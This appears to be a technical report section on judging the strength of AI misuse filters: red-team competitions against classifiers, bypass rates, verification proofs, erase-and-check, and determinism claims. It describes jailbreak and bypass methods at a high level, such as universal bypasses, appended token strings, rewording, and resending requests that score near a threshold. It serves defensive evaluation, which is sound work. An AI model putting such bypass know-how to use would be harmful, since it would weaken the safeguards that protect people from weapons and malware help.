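Testers' pay should depend on whether they defeat the safeguards. In Clymer and colleagues' example, contractors earn a wage plus a bonus for doing so, and competition entrants are paid only for results. None of the contractors owns shares in the developer, because a shareholder may prefer that the product pass. The developer also does not train the filter on the testers' attempts, except through the same routine fixes it makes in real use. Otherwise the filter could learn to stop these testers while remaining weak against everyone else.

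The developer also chooses how much feedback to give testers. A real attacker often can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one and loses time acting on the wrong one. The developer can imitate this by penalising wrong submissions. Alternatively, it can let testers submit freely and learn their scores, or even tell them the right answers in advance. More help makes testers faster, so a claim based on their times is more cautious, possibly so cautious that the developer can't meet its own requirement.

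### Grading the results and recording the gaps

The guarded model may still refuse a request that gets past the filter, so the grader has to judge the model's answer. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one kind of attack succeeded 74% of the time against a model without extra safeguards and 3% of the time when a guard model screened the traffic. The automated grader declined to score some answers, and counting these as harmless would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence. A developer should state how it treated such cases and have experts check a sample of the grades.

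A safety case needs a record of what nobody tried, because each gap is a possible defeater. The institute's five steps don't include making this record. For the chat service, the gaps might be that no tester wrote in Swahili, uploaded an image or worked for more than 100 hours. The record should also include limits that follow from the payment rules. For example, if testers receive the full reward for a half-detailed answer, the test is little evidence of how hard it is to get a complete one.

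The institute recommends that outsiders gather or assess the evidence, and sees value in publishing the final justification with sensitive details removed. Its reassessment step matters more here than in ordinary testing, where a miss rate can stay accurate as long as the traffic stays the same. Once someone publishes a way to bypass the filter, everyone else may need only a few minutes of reading to do it too.

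### Anthropic's first competition

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To test the filters, they invited 405 people to a competition that offered up to $15,000 for a universal bypass, and about 183 took an active part. The testers knew how the system was built and had to get answers to ten questions. For most of the competition, they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. Usage logs suggest that they worked for about 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

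The grader compared each answer with what a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions in at least half as much detail as that model, though nine answered more than six that well. One report at first seemed to succeed completely, but it had benefited from a software error that let text through for a while after the filter correctly flagged it. Sharma and colleagues also found that some answers scored well mainly because they were long, so the scores probably exaggerate how much useful help the testers obtained.

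The filter in this competition was a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points was a different system, with smaller filters and a policy limited to chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it with automated attempts, including kinds absent from its training data. Adding the filters raised the share of attempts blocked from 14% to 95% and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. No single system achieved the thousands of hours, the 95% and the 0.38 points together.

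### Separating the filter from the model's own refusals

All of these results are for a filter and a guarded model together. To separate the two contributions, Sharma and colleagues ran a random 10% of the competition prompts against several configurations.

| Configuration | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model trained only to be helpful | 16% |
| Model also trained to refuse harmful requests | 14% |
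| The same model with an input filter | 2% |
| The same model with input and output filters | 0.5% |

Refusal training stopped about one in eight of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. The two filters stopped about 96% of the rest. This is good evidence that the filters provided most of the protection against these prompts. But the prompts were fixed, so the comparison does not show how much effort someone who could adapt to each safeguard would need to defeat it. The testers had also often changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards, which probably explains why even the unprotected model gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time.

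### The successor system

Cunningham and colleagues ran similar competitions on four designs, with eight questions and rewards that eventually reached $35,000. They counted a bypass as high-risk if it drew out answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The compute figures below are relative to their own version of the earlier design, which differs from the systems that Sharma and colleagues tested.

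| System | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Two-stage filter with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

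In the newest system, a lightweight probe screens all traffic and passes only about 5.5% of it to a larger filter, so the system uses about one-fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier needs. Its false-block rate is low enough for a public product, unlike that of the 2025 prototype.

The improvement in robustness is less certain. The newest system has the lowest rate of high-risk bypasses, but the counts are small. If it and the earliest design in the table were equally robust, it would still account for at most one of their 14 combined bypasses about 15% of the time. For the last two systems, the testers also got higher rewards and better information about the grading, which should have made bypasses easier to find and so counts in the filters' favour. Some of the questions were also new, and the guarded models differed.

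Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system and found one high-risk bypass. The person who found it reported 30 hours of work. The total is closer to the time a whole community of attackers would need per bypass, so a safety case about lone attackers can't cite it as the time needed to defeat the filter.

Bypassing a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two methods that had worked against the earlier design to a set of difficult science questions, and the guarded model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who can't recognise the wrong answers would lose more time. The gap between the two methods suggests that somebody may find a third that reduces accuracy less, so a developer should be careful about relying on this effect in a safety case.

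### OpenAI's figures for Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) reports that the GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in the model's own refusals and lists its filters as a separate layer, so the figure can't support a claim about a filter's miss rate. It is also weak evidence about attacker effort, because OpenAI didn't report the number of requests or hours of testing behind it.

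OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes jailbreak tests that the company ran without its production filters. For the fixed test sets, OpenAI used prompts that other AI models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, and it expected those earlier models to score badly. If the 91.5% comes from a similar set, part of the gap between Astra and Sol reflects how OpenAI chose the prompts. But half of the prompts in each set came from an attacking model that had played no part in Astra's training, which is a reasonable check on whether Astra had only learned to recognise familiar attacks.

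A second test in the system card comes closer to measuring attacker effort. Automated attackers respond to the model's answers over several turns, and OpenAI reports the results by number of attempts. The model succeeds at n attempts only if it avoids giving harmful help in all of them. A model that does very well at n = 1 can do poorly at n = 100, so the whole curve is more useful than any one point. Astra did better than earlier models.

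Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for such weaknesses, used the same kind of count for prompt injections. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of at least one success against Astra with safeguards enabled, compared with 27.0% against Sol. Prompt injections come from third parties, so this result can't replace a test with users who ask for harmful help.

OpenAI also re-runs old jailbreaks against new models, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). These regression tests can reveal that an old weakness has come back. Passing them is weak evidence that a model resists jailbreaks nobody has found yet.

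### What "no universal bypass found" supports

No tester in the competition found a universal bypass of Anthropic's newest filter in 1,736 hours. If every hour of testing had the same chance of success, the 95% upper limit on the rate of discovery would be about 3/N per hour, as with clean tests, or one universal bypass per 580 hours for N = 1,736. The result is therefore good evidence that such testers can't defeat the filter in an afternoon, but poor evidence that it would withstand a large public. A thousand people who each search for an hour a day put in 1,736 hours in less than two days.

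The assumption that all testing hours are equal is also doubtful, because a competition in which most people give up after a day or two of work can miss a bypass that takes a week, however many people enter. In the first competition, 183 active testers spent 4,720 hours in total, or about 26 hours each. Cunningham and colleagues later found four universal bypasses of their version of the earlier design, which took 27 hours on average, and one of the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. To claim that defeating a filter takes at least 200 hours, a developer needs capable testers who have each spent 200 hours trying and failed.

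Testers' skill can matter more than the hours they spend. Testers in the competition found no universal bypass of the two-stage filter without a probe, but experts working outside the competition did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The competition's result was accurate, but it would have been wrong to conclude from it that no universal bypass existed. The competition still supports a claim about people like its entrants who lack such tools. That claim should expire early, because novices may soon have tools that only experts have today.

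The result is also specific to the version of the system and the set of questions tested. In the first competition, the hardest question was answered in only four reports and the easiest in more than 30, so a different choice of ten questions could have changed the outcome. Anthropic has cited large-scale red-teaming of earlier versions of its filters as evidence for later safeguards, alongside newer tests of systems about to be released. This is a sensible use of old results, provided the new tests are thorough enough to reveal weaknesses introduced by retraining.

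Two defences that no attack has defeated can deserve different amounts of trust. *The Same Zero* (2026) compares two such defences for an AI agent. One relied on the model's refusals. The other checked each action against a record that attackers could not change, and it blocked every harmful action even though adaptive attacks got the model to propose one in 53.3% of cases. The second defence has a structural reason to hold against untried attacks, as long as attackers cannot change the record. A learned filter is more like the first, because its success depends on how a trained model responds to each new input. Further searching for attacks can make a bypass seem less likely, but ruling one out would take a proof.

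## What mathematical proof can establish about a filter

A proof can rule out a bypass, but only among the inputs it covers. Formal verification, the usual name for such proofs about software and neural networks, aims to show that a property holds for every input in a defined set. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write this as

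for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) is true,

where f is the network, X is the set of inputs and ψ is the property. For a filter, ψ might be "the score is above the threshold". A test checks one x at a time. A proof covers all of X, including inputs nobody has thought of, so it doesn't matter how the inputs arrive or how hard an attacker tries.

According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), an attempt at verification ends in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

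The word "provable" sometimes refers to a weaker guarantee than one that holds for every input in a set. For example, the "provable safety risk bounds" that *C-SafeGen* (2026) offers for language models are conformal limits on an error rate.

### Why text is difficult

A verifier can check whether a network's answer stays the same for every image produced by changing each pixel value by a small amount. This works because all the images in that range look alike to a person. Sentences have no equivalent range. "How do I detect ransomware?" and "How do I write ransomware?" differ by one word but have very different meanings, and two requests for the same malware may have no words in common.

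Verifiers can instead work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside a model, and draw a region around the embedding of a sentence. But most points in the region don't represent any sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this the embedding gap. They also found that small regions are easier to verify but contain fewer sentences that the developer hasn't already seen.

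The other difficulty is that the time needed for exact verification can grow exponentially with the network's size, since the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks. Faster methods calculate a range that is guaranteed to contain the output, but the range can be too wide. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, one layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the two results. The output is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A method that records only the range of each intermediate result calculates −2 to 2 for both, and adding these gives −4 to 4 for the output. Over many layers these errors build up until the range includes both sides of the threshold, and the result is inconclusive.

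Transformers, the networks behind language models, are especially hard to verify. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) verified transformer classifiers with up to six layers while letting the embedding of one word vary. Their most precise method took about 16 minutes per task on the six-layer models for one dataset. By comparison, Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, has 32 layers.

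*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that computing the worst case can be intractable even for a single attention head, one of the units that relate words to each other. GPT-2 small has 144 heads. The worst case for one head is easy to compute if the only allowed changes are word substitutions from a fixed list, but such a list covers few of the ways to reword a request.

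### Checking only the last layer

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, avoid the problem of size by leaving out most of the network. They trained three filters, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In each filter, the transformer turns the text into a list of d numbers, x₁ to x_d, called its representation. The last layer computes a weighted sum and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

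z = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b, score = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The method has four steps:

1. Run known harmful examples through the filter and record their representations. Kezins and colleagues used 10,000 exchanges from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic statements.
2. Draw a box around these points by recording the lowest value l_i and the highest value u_i of each number.
3. Find the point in the box with the lowest score. The score rises with z, so it is enough to make z as small as possible, and each term can be minimised separately. If w_i is positive, the worst value is l_i, and if it is negative, the worst value is u_i. This gives z_min = Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b.
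4. Compare the score at z_min with the threshold. If it is higher, the filter blocks every point in the box. If not, the box contains at least one point that the filter lets through.

Suppose the input has only two numbers, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0, so z = 2x₁ − x₂. The threshold is 0.5, which corresponds to z = 0. In the first box, x₁ runs from 1 to 3 and x₂ from 0 to 4. The smallest z occurs at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4, so z_min = 2 − 4 = −2. The score at that point is 0.12, which is below the threshold, so the box fails. If x₂ runs only from 0 to 1, then z_min = 2 − 1 = 1, the score is 0.73 and the box passes.

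The first box can fail even if the filter catches every known harmful example. Suppose the examples are at (1, 0), (2, 2) and (3, 4). Each has z = 2 and a score of 0.88, so the filter blocks all three. The smallest box around them is still the first box, which fails at the corner (1, 4), far from any example. Kezins and colleagues reduced this problem by rotating the box to follow the data. In this example, the rotated box shrinks to the line segment through the three points and passes. They also tried grouping the examples into clusters and drawing a separate box around each.

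### Results for three filters

Every box configuration failed for all three filters, whether Kezins and colleagues used one box or several. They also tried a probabilistic version, which replaces the box with a mixture of bell-shaped distributions fitted to the same points and calculates how much of the mixture scores above the threshold. They tested an "optimal" threshold, which balances the two kinds of error, and a "pessimistic" one, which is low enough to catch all 100 harmful examples in a test set. The last column below follows from the precision and recall they report for that test set, which also had 100 harmless examples.

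| Filter | Boxes | Mixture coverage, optimal threshold | Harmful test examples caught, optimal threshold | Mixture coverage, pessimistic threshold | Harmless test examples blocked, pessimistic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | All configurations failed | 55% | 86% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | All configurations failed | 90% | 85% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All configurations failed | 80% | 100% | 80% | 3% |

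Some of the 10,000 harmful examples scored very low, down to 0.070 for BERT (optimal threshold 0.48), 0.002 for GPT-2 (0.37) and 0.003 for Llama (0.80). A single box around all the examples has to include these, so it was bound to fail. Kezins and colleagues reasonably take the low scores as confirmation that the failures are real, but running the filters on the examples would have revealed the same weakness. The results for several boxes are harder to interpret, because clustering can leave out unusual examples.

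Some of the low scores may also reflect doubtful labels. In one of the two low-scoring exchanges that Kezins and colleagues print, the user lists sexist remarks and the model replies with an unrelated comment about news articles. Whether this counts as harmful depends on whether the policy applies to the request or to the whole exchange.

The mixture coverage is calculated exactly, but from a fitted distribution that may fit the data badly. For Llama, it implies that the filter misses 20% of harmful examples, yet the filter missed none of the 100 in the test. If the true miss rate were 20%, the chance of missing none would be less than one in a billion. For BERT, the coverage at the pessimistic threshold of 0.13 is 100%, even though one known harmful example scored 0.070. These percentages are therefore better read as rough estimates than as guarantees, and a direct count of the examples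 below the threshold would be easier to trust.

### What a failed or passed box means

A failing point need not correspond to any real prompt. A box contains infinitely many points, but a model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit can receive only finitely many prompts. The worst corner also sets every number in the representation, 4,096 of them for Llama, to its least favourable value at once, and possibly no text produces that combination.

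Kezins and colleagues couldn't turn the failing points back into text, and call this "fundamentally impossible". That claim is too strong for points that come from a prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard GPT-style models, different prompts almost always have different final representations. The representation therefore identifies the prompt in principle, although the paper gives no efficient way to recover it from the final representation alone. But a failing corner usually doesn't come from any prompt. A real prompt may be close enough to the corner to fail too, but the calculation can't show whether one is.

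If a box passed, the filter would block every prompt whose representation fell inside it. The proof would not cover harmful prompts outside the box, and there could be many. When Kezins and colleagues built a single box for Llama from 9,900 harmful examples, it contained only 23 of the 100 they had held back. They attribute this to the wide spread of the model's representations of harm. The number of dimensions probably explains much of the low coverage. A new example has about a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the original 9,900 in any one dimension. If the 4,096 dimensions varied independently, only about 44% of new examples would fall inside the range in all of them.

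A larger box would contain more harmful prompts, but also more harmless ones. GPT-2's single box contained 83% of the held-out harmful examples, with a precision of 56%. To pass verification on that box, the filter would have to block every prompt inside it, including the harmless ones.

Even a box that passed would add little to an ordinary test. Checking whether a new prompt falls inside the box requires running the filter's transformer on it, and one more step gives the filter's score. The filter would block every test prompt inside the box, and perhaps some outside it, so the share of harmful test prompts inside the box cannot exceed the share the filter catches in the same test.

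The study also covers only toxicity, so the boxes contain no requests for weapons or malware. Kezins and colleagues used filters they had trained themselves, not commercial products. The proof concerns only the last layer, so it can't show that the transformer gives a reworded request a similar representation, which is what a developer most needs to know about jailbreaks.

### Guarantees for limited changes to the text

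Other methods define the region in terms of the text itself. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure called erase-and-check, which works with any existing filter. Some attacks add a string of meaningless text to the end of a harmful request. To guard against strings of up to 20 tokens, the system runs the filter on the whole request, then on the request without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It blocks the request if the filter flags any of the 21 versions. If an attacker has added 20 tokens or fewer, one of those versions is the original request, so the system blocks the altered request whenever the filter would have blocked the original.

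This proof takes a few lines and holds for a filter of any size. With Llama 2 as the filter, the guarantee covered 92% of harmful prompts, because Llama 2 recognised 92% of them when no text was added. The guarantee doesn't apply if the attacker rewords or translates the request.

The number of filter runs needed depends on where the attacker may add text. For a 100-token request and up to 20 added tokens, the system needs 21 runs if the addition is at the end and about 2,000 if it is a single block anywhere. If the tokens can be scattered through the request, it needs more than 10²⁰, which is impossible in practice. More runs also make it more likely that a harmless request is blocked. Llama 2 with 21 runs wrongly blocked 3% of harmless prompts. The chat service's filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, which could rise to about 10% if shortened requests set it off as often as whole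 ones do.

Randomized smoothing covers a wider range of edits. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, delete most of the words in a text at random, classify what is left, and repeat this thousands of times. The label with the most votes wins. Changing a few words of the original can't alter the result much, because most of the shortened copies don't contain those words. If p is the share of words deleted, μ₁ a lower limit on the winner's share of the votes and μ₂ an upper limit on the runner-up's, the label stays the same for any r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

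r = log_p[(2 + μ₂ − μ₁)/2], rounded down.

With p = 0.9, μ₁ = 0.95 and μ₂ = 0.05, the guarantee covers five edits. A unanimous vote would raise that to only six. Huang and colleagues tested the method on tasks such as spam detection and news classification. The median guarantee was two to eight edits for texts averaging 38 to 385 words, and accuracy on unaltered texts fell by 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points. Because the vote shares are estimated from random samples, each guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

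The method used 1,000 filter runs for each decision and another 4,000 for the guarantee. For the chat service, the decisions alone would take a billion runs a day. A later version, *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), deletes more words from longer texts and increases the average number of edits covered by more than 50%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that counting edits is only a "syntactic surrogate" for preserving meaning. Someone who rewrites a request in their own words will usually change more than eight words.

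Proofs can also show what filters cannot do. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. This rules out a general proof that a fast prompt filter can protect every model, but it doesn't mean that filters for existing models must fail, because the model in the proof may be contrived.

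### Wording the claim

A developer who uses erase-and-check could claim that if version 3 of the filter blocks a request at threshold 0.7, the system also blocks that request with up to 20 tokens added at the end. None of the three filters that Kezins and colleagues tested qualifies for a claim based on their boxes. For a filter that did pass, the safety case could properly contain this sentence:

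*Version 3 of the filter, at threshold 0.7, blocks every input whose final-layer representation lies in region R, and this proof does not cover harmful inputs whose representations lie outside R.*

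## What determinism does and does not show

"Deterministic" has at least four meanings in this field. A learned filter can have three of the properties below and still have a very high miss rate. This matters because many suppliers advertise "deterministic" guardrails, and a filter that always gives the same verdict on the same input can sound nearly as trustworthy as one with a proof.

| Property | Meaning | Can a learned filter have it? | Evidence |
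|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible | The same input gives the same output under the same configuration | Yes, usually at some cost in speed | Repeated runs under different server loads, or a proof about the software that runs the filter |
| Always runs | No item can skip the check | Yes, if the software around the filter enforces it | Code review, attempts to go around the filter, comparison of logs |
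| Fixed decision rule | The same score always leads to the same action | Yes | The code and the recorded threshold |
| Predictable | People can know the verdict on a new input in advance | Not in general | A proof for a defined set of inputs; tests on new samples give only an error rate |

A product can combine these properties with a learned judgement. In Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails*, a language model scores each message and the software blocks any message below a set pass mark. An engineer can check the comparison with the pass mark in a minute, but the score is still a learned judgement. To save time, the judge for incoming messages runs only once per unique message, so the accurate claim is that the system checks every distinct message.

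Some people use "determinism" in an even weaker sense. Rao (2026), in *Decision models like Jev don’t explain their answers*, applies it to the fixed data format in which models such as Jev return their answers. A program can rely on finding "true" or "false" in the right place, whether or not the answer is correct.

Evidence that a filter has one property doesn't show that it has another. For example, during the 11-month gap in Anthropic's filtering, repeated tests of the filter's scores would not have revealed that contractors' chats were bypassing it.

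### Why temperature zero does not make output reproducible

A language model writes by scoring every possible next token and choosing one. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice, and at temperature zero the model always takes the token with the highest score. Rounding can change the scores, however, so a language model used as a judge may give different verdicts on the same input even at temperature zero. Rounding can also change the scores of probes and simple classifiers, which have no temperature setting because they don't choose tokens.

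Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an example. If a computer adds 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because it has rounded away the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A large network computes its scores from an enormous number of such sums.

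Servers process requests in batches. When a batch is large, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can compute whole sums by itself. When the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and combine the partial results. This changes the order of the additions, so the last digits of a user's result depend on how many other people are using the service.

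Thinking Machines Lab showed that the unpredictable order in which parallel cores finish their work doesn't explain why language models' outputs vary in ordinary use, though engineers had often thought it did. The same multiplication on the same GPU gives identical bits every time, provided the batch stays the same. Changing the GPU or the software version can also change the result.

### The 2025 experiment and later work

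Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large language model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, but the choice affected the rest of the text.

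The company fixed this by rewriting the relevant GPU programs, called kernels, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first version of the fix and 42 seconds with a faster one, which is 62% longer than with the standard software.

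Others soon reduced the slowdown. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reported an overhead of about 34% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that this mode reduced throughput by 24 to 36% when it processed requests in bulk. The reduction could be larger when only some requests needed reproducible output. With one such request out of 11, all 11 had to use the slower kernels, and the server's speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

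Their alternative generates text at full speed and then recomputes it in blocks of a fixed size, so the additions happen in the same order every time. If a token differs, the system discards it and everything after it, and continues from there. In the same mixed traffic, this ran at 911 tokens per second. *CoRun* (2026) instead uses padding to keep the batch shape constant, so it can keep using most of the standard kernels.

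Switching on a deterministic mode is not enough to show that output is reproducible. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, two programs for running language models, by changing the batch, splitting prompts into different pieces, reusing stored intermediate results, and comparing tokens the model had written with the same tokens supplied as part of a prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of four set-ups gave bit-identical results in every test, but the fourth matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between written and supplied tokens. On Gemma 3 4B, all four set-ups had mismatches in every kind of test. A developer therefore has to repeat such tests on the filter's own model and hardware.

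Qin and colleagues also built their own system, which passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and supplied computer-checked proofs that it is reproducible. Such proofs are feasible for large networks because they only have to show that the same operations happen in the same order, not what the network computes. Proofs about what a filter blocks are not feasible for networks of that size. The proofs' definition of determinism does not require correct output, so a filter that let every request through would satisfy it.

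### How much rounding matters to a filter

Bitwise equality is a very strict test, and most tiny differences don't affect a verdict. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) ran a small language model on the same text alone and in batches of 32. The top-ranked token changed in 62 of 32,640 cases, or 0.19%. All 62 were near-ties, with the top two tokens' scores less than 0.05 apart. Running the text alone a second time changed nothing. *MarginGate* (2026) tested larger models and found that 0.3 to 1.3% of tokens changed.

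Rounding should change the verdict of a filter that computes a single score only when the score is near the threshold. If rounding moves scores by up to 0.001 and the threshold is 0.7, only requests that score between 0.699 and 0.701 can get a different verdict. A judge that writes out its reasoning before the verdict is more sensitive to rounding, because its text can diverge at any token. Gond and colleagues found that once one token differed, most texts matched very little after it.

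Studies of refusals by language models give some idea of the effect on safety decisions. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), models switched between refusing and complying on the same prompt at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature 1. A single run misclassified 7.6% of prompts. Batching may not be the only source of variation at temperature zero. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) isolated the effect of which requests shared a batch and found no overall change in refusals, though its test could have missed an effect smaller than about 4.7 percentage points. The few decisions that did change mostly shifted towards unsafe answers. The candidate flips disappeared with kernels that give the same result for any batch size.

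For most filters, rounding is a small problem compared with a 5% miss rate. It matters most for requests near the threshold, since a user can resend such a request until it passes.

### Reproducible but not predictable

ISO/IEC TR 5469 observes that a deterministic model's output can still seem probabilistic because the environment has too many possible states and keeps changing and expanding (clause 8.4.1, Bureau of Indian Standards edition). Good behaviour in a finite number of states doesn't ensure an appropriate reaction in every other state. People often call such systems "non-predictable" even though the algorithm itself is deterministic (clause 9.2.4).

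For the invented chat service, the environment is everything that people might type. Suppose the developer removes every source of variation, so that each possible request always gets the same score. Nobody has a list of those scores, and the only general way to learn a new request's score is to run the filter on it after the request has arrived.

A filter's result on one request is also an uncertain guide to its result on a similar one. TR 5469 warns that attackers can often change a model's output drastically by making tiny, carefully chosen changes to its input. A reproducible filter might block a request every time but pass it every time with an extra comma, and neither result could be inferred from the other.

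A deterministic filter still has a miss rate, because nobody knows which request will come next. TR 5469 says statistical reasoning about the operating environment is relatively new in functional safety, where engineers have mainly used such reasoning for random hardware failures and for software with a long record of use. It recommends systematic verification and validation to deal with the apparent unpredictability and mentions explainable AI as a possible future solution.

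### One request 1,000 times, and 100 attempts

Leena AI's *What are Deterministic Guardrails?* compares a deterministic guardrail to a keycard reader that works the same way "1,000 times in a row". That reader will also open every time for a stolen card, so determinism does not show that a guardrail's decisions are correct.

Suppose a tester sends one harmful request to a reproducible filter 1,000 times, and the filter blocks it every time. If these were 1,000 independent tests, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate would be about 0.3%. But the first result determined the other 999, so the tester has one test. With n = 1, the formula for clean tests gives

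1 − p = 0.05, so p = 95%.

The result therefore supports only the claim that the filter misses at most 95% of harmful requests, which is almost useless. The other 999 runs are evidence that the result is reproducible, but only for that request and under the server loads that occurred during the test. To estimate the miss rate, the tester should have sent 1,000 different requests.

Repetition has the opposite effect on a filter that errs at random. If it has an independent 1% chance of missing a harmful request on each attempt, the chance of at least one miss in 100 attempts is

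1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A reproducible filter that misses 1% of harmful requests has the same average miss rate as one that misses each harmful request with 1% probability, but its misses are concentrated in particular requests. Like other systematic failures, these misses recur whenever the same conditions do.

| What the user does | Filter that errs at random | Reproducible filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sends one harmful request once | 1% chance of a miss | 1% chance of a miss |
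| Sends the same request 100 times | 63% chance of at least one miss | 1% chance of at least one miss |
| Sends 100 wordings, each with an independent 1% chance | 63% chance of at least one miss | 63% chance of at least one miss |
| Resends a request that got through | 1% chance of another miss | Certain miss |

The second row is a real advantage of the reproducible filter, since resubmitting the same request doesn't help the user. An operator could get much of this advantage with a random filter by storing each verdict and reusing it for identical requests. The advantage disappears once the user changes the wording. In the last row the reproducible filter is worse, because a wording that gets past it once will keep getting past it. It also gives attackers clearer feedback, because its results don't depend on chance. But the developer can confirm the weakness with one run and check later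 that a fix has removed it.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

The most ambitious commercial claims are about products that use formal logic. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a model's answers with a customer's written rules. AWS's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows* (2025) promises explanations based on "mathematically verifiable, deterministic formal logic". The checks are mainly meant to catch false statements and breaches of those rules, rather than dangerous content, but a supplier could make the same argument for a safety filter.

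Software has to translate ordinary language into formal logic at two points before it can apply the logic. The first is when a customer uploads a policy document. An automated process breaks the document into units, translates each into formal logic and combines the results, and the customer can then review and edit the rules, as AWS explains in a blog post. The second is when the product is in use and has to translate the question and the model's answer. The translation step is learned, because the product uses multiple foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) to translate language into logic, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*

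One of AWS's own examples is an airline that accepts corrections to the spelling of a name only by email and within 24 hours of purchase. In logical form, with h for the hours since purchase, this might be:

sent by email and h ≤ 24 → the airline accepts the correction.

Suppose a customer writes at three in the afternoon, "I booked yesterday morning. Can I still email you a correction?" The airline's chatbot says yes. If the translation sets h, the hours since booking, to 30, the logic rejects the chatbot's answer. If it reads "yesterday" as one day and sets h to 24, the logic proves that the answer is right. Every step of the proof is valid, but the customer still gets a wrong answer.

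The guarantee therefore holds only if the formal rules accurately represent the policy and the translation accurately represents the conversation. Applying the rules deterministically is still useful because it prevents reasoning mistakes, which language models do make, and leaves a record of which rule led to the verdict. A reviewer can read and correct the rules once, but nobody reviews the translation of each conversation before the verdict.

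AWS's figures and instructions fit this reading. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promises "provable assurance" and, in the same sentence, "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. The accuracy figure presumably covers the whole process, including translation, because a valid proof has no error rate. The figure is also only for correct responses, all of which would be detected by a check that approved everything, so a safety case would need the share of wrong answers that the product approves. In its documentation, AWS tells customers to test the translation with sample questions and answers. In *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), it acknowledges that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

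AWS's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* criticises using one language model to judge another, because "one probabilistic system validating another" cannot give a formal guarantee. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the translation step.

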